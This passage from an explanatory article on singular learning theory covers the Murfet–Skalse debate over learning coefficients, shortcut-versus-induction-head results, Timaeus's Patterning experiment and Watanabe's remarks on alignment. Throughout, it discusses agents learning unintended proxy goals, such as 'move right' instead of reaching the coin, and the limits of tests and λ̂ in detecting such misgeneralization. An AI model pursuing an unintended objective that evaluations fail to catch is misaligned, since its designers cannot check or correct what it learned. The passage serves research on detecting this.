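The objection still holds without it. In the a·b² model, changing only the test output can change whether the flatter edge is right, while the training loss and learning coefficients stay the same. A theorem stated only in terms of the training loss and learning coefficients therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

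Murfet agreed that a model could have a lower coefficient at an intuitively more complicated function, since the coefficient depends on the model. Skalse had in mind something closer to the length of the shortest program for a function, which doesn't depend on the model. Murfet thought the two measures were related but different.

Murfet then separated two questions. The first is how models with more parameters than examples can predict well at all. Murfet considered this close to resolved, apart from open questions about finite data, gradient descent and the theorems' technical conditions. The second is why neural networks in particular predict well on natural data. Murfet said the existing results were far from answering this, though they reduce it to asking why the loss, λ and the singular fluctuation ν are low for such networks. Skalse replied that this was essentially the criticism,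 and both thought the theory more promising for explaining sudden changes during training.

Skalse's own explanation is that functions with short programs take up far more of a network's parameter space, and that gradient descent resembles random sampling from the parameters that fit the training data. This is more definite about which functions networks tend to learn, but it doesn't easily rank objectives. "Move right" seems shorter than "go to the coin", but the agent sees pixels, and whether a coin or a wall is easier to recognize depends on the architecture. Langosco and colleagues similarly expected agents to learn proxies that use simpler features or give more frequent feedback, but offered no way to compute which one an agent would learn.

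Skalse and a commenter also disagreed about how much gradient descent's difference from Bayesian sampling matters. Skalse considered it minor, while the commenter thought it essential for explaining why networks that learn modular addition sometimes memorize the answers although a general solution exists. Skalse answered that memorizing has some posterior probability too, and asked whether it occurs more often than that probability predicts. Comparing how often training produces each of two competing objectives with their posterior probabilities would likewise show whether posterior odds help predict which one a network learns.

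Some theorems avoid the question by analyzing gradient training directly. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) studies a transformer that can fit its training data perfectly with a shortcut based on position. The shortcut fails on test data, where positions vary independently. The alternative is an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The paper proves that training avoids the shortcut if the data are diverse enough, and that the required diversity increases with the number of possible trigger tokens. The result covers only one task, one architecture and one training procedure, but it predicts behavior on new data without using λ.

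### Linking data, structure and behavior

Readers of an online introduction to singular learning theory asked whether any of the theory's theorems quantify behavior outside the training distribution. One answer cited the two 2007 papers by Yamazaki, Watanabe and their coworkers. Another was that existing work covered the training distribution, and that work on other distributions was under way but not yet public. A later reply was that such a theorem now existed, although whether it belonged to singular learning theory depended on the definition. Bushnaq's bound for arbitrary inputs fits that description, but it doesn't show which objective an agent will pursue before correct labels arrive.

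Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues at the research organization Timaeus are trying to fill this gap by studying networks' internal structure. They hypothesize that the training data shape the geometry of the loss, that this geometry reflects the mechanisms inside the network, and that these mechanisms determine its behavior on new inputs. If so, two networks that perform identically on every evaluation could still differ in a measurable way.

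*Patterning* tests the link between data and mechanisms in a language model with three million parameters. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to induction heads, then changed the weight of those tokens in training. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a weight of four, they formed earlier, and networks often had three of them instead of one or two. The bracket experiment goes further by testing the link between data and behavior on sequences left out of training. The researchers had an advantage in that experiment because they already knew both rules and had networks that followed each.

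Watanabe's 2024 review discusses alignment, meaning AI that works as its designer intended. Each parameter in a classical model has a definite role, so one can inspect the fitted values to see why the model gives a certain answer. Even someone who knows every parameter of a singular model can't check in this way whether it has learned what its designer intended, because a single weight has no fixed meaning.

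The weights still determine what the network does on any input, so one can test it on levels with the coin moved. Such tests miss situations that nobody has thought to try. Reading the objective from the weights would help in those situations, but singular learning theory currently offers only summaries such as λ̂.

Watanabe adds that sudden jumps of the posterior between regions make it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong. In the mouse experiment, λ̂ rose sharply when the mouse switched from seeking the corner to seeking the cheese, the goal the designers wanted. A switch to a more complicated unintended goal could produce the same rise.
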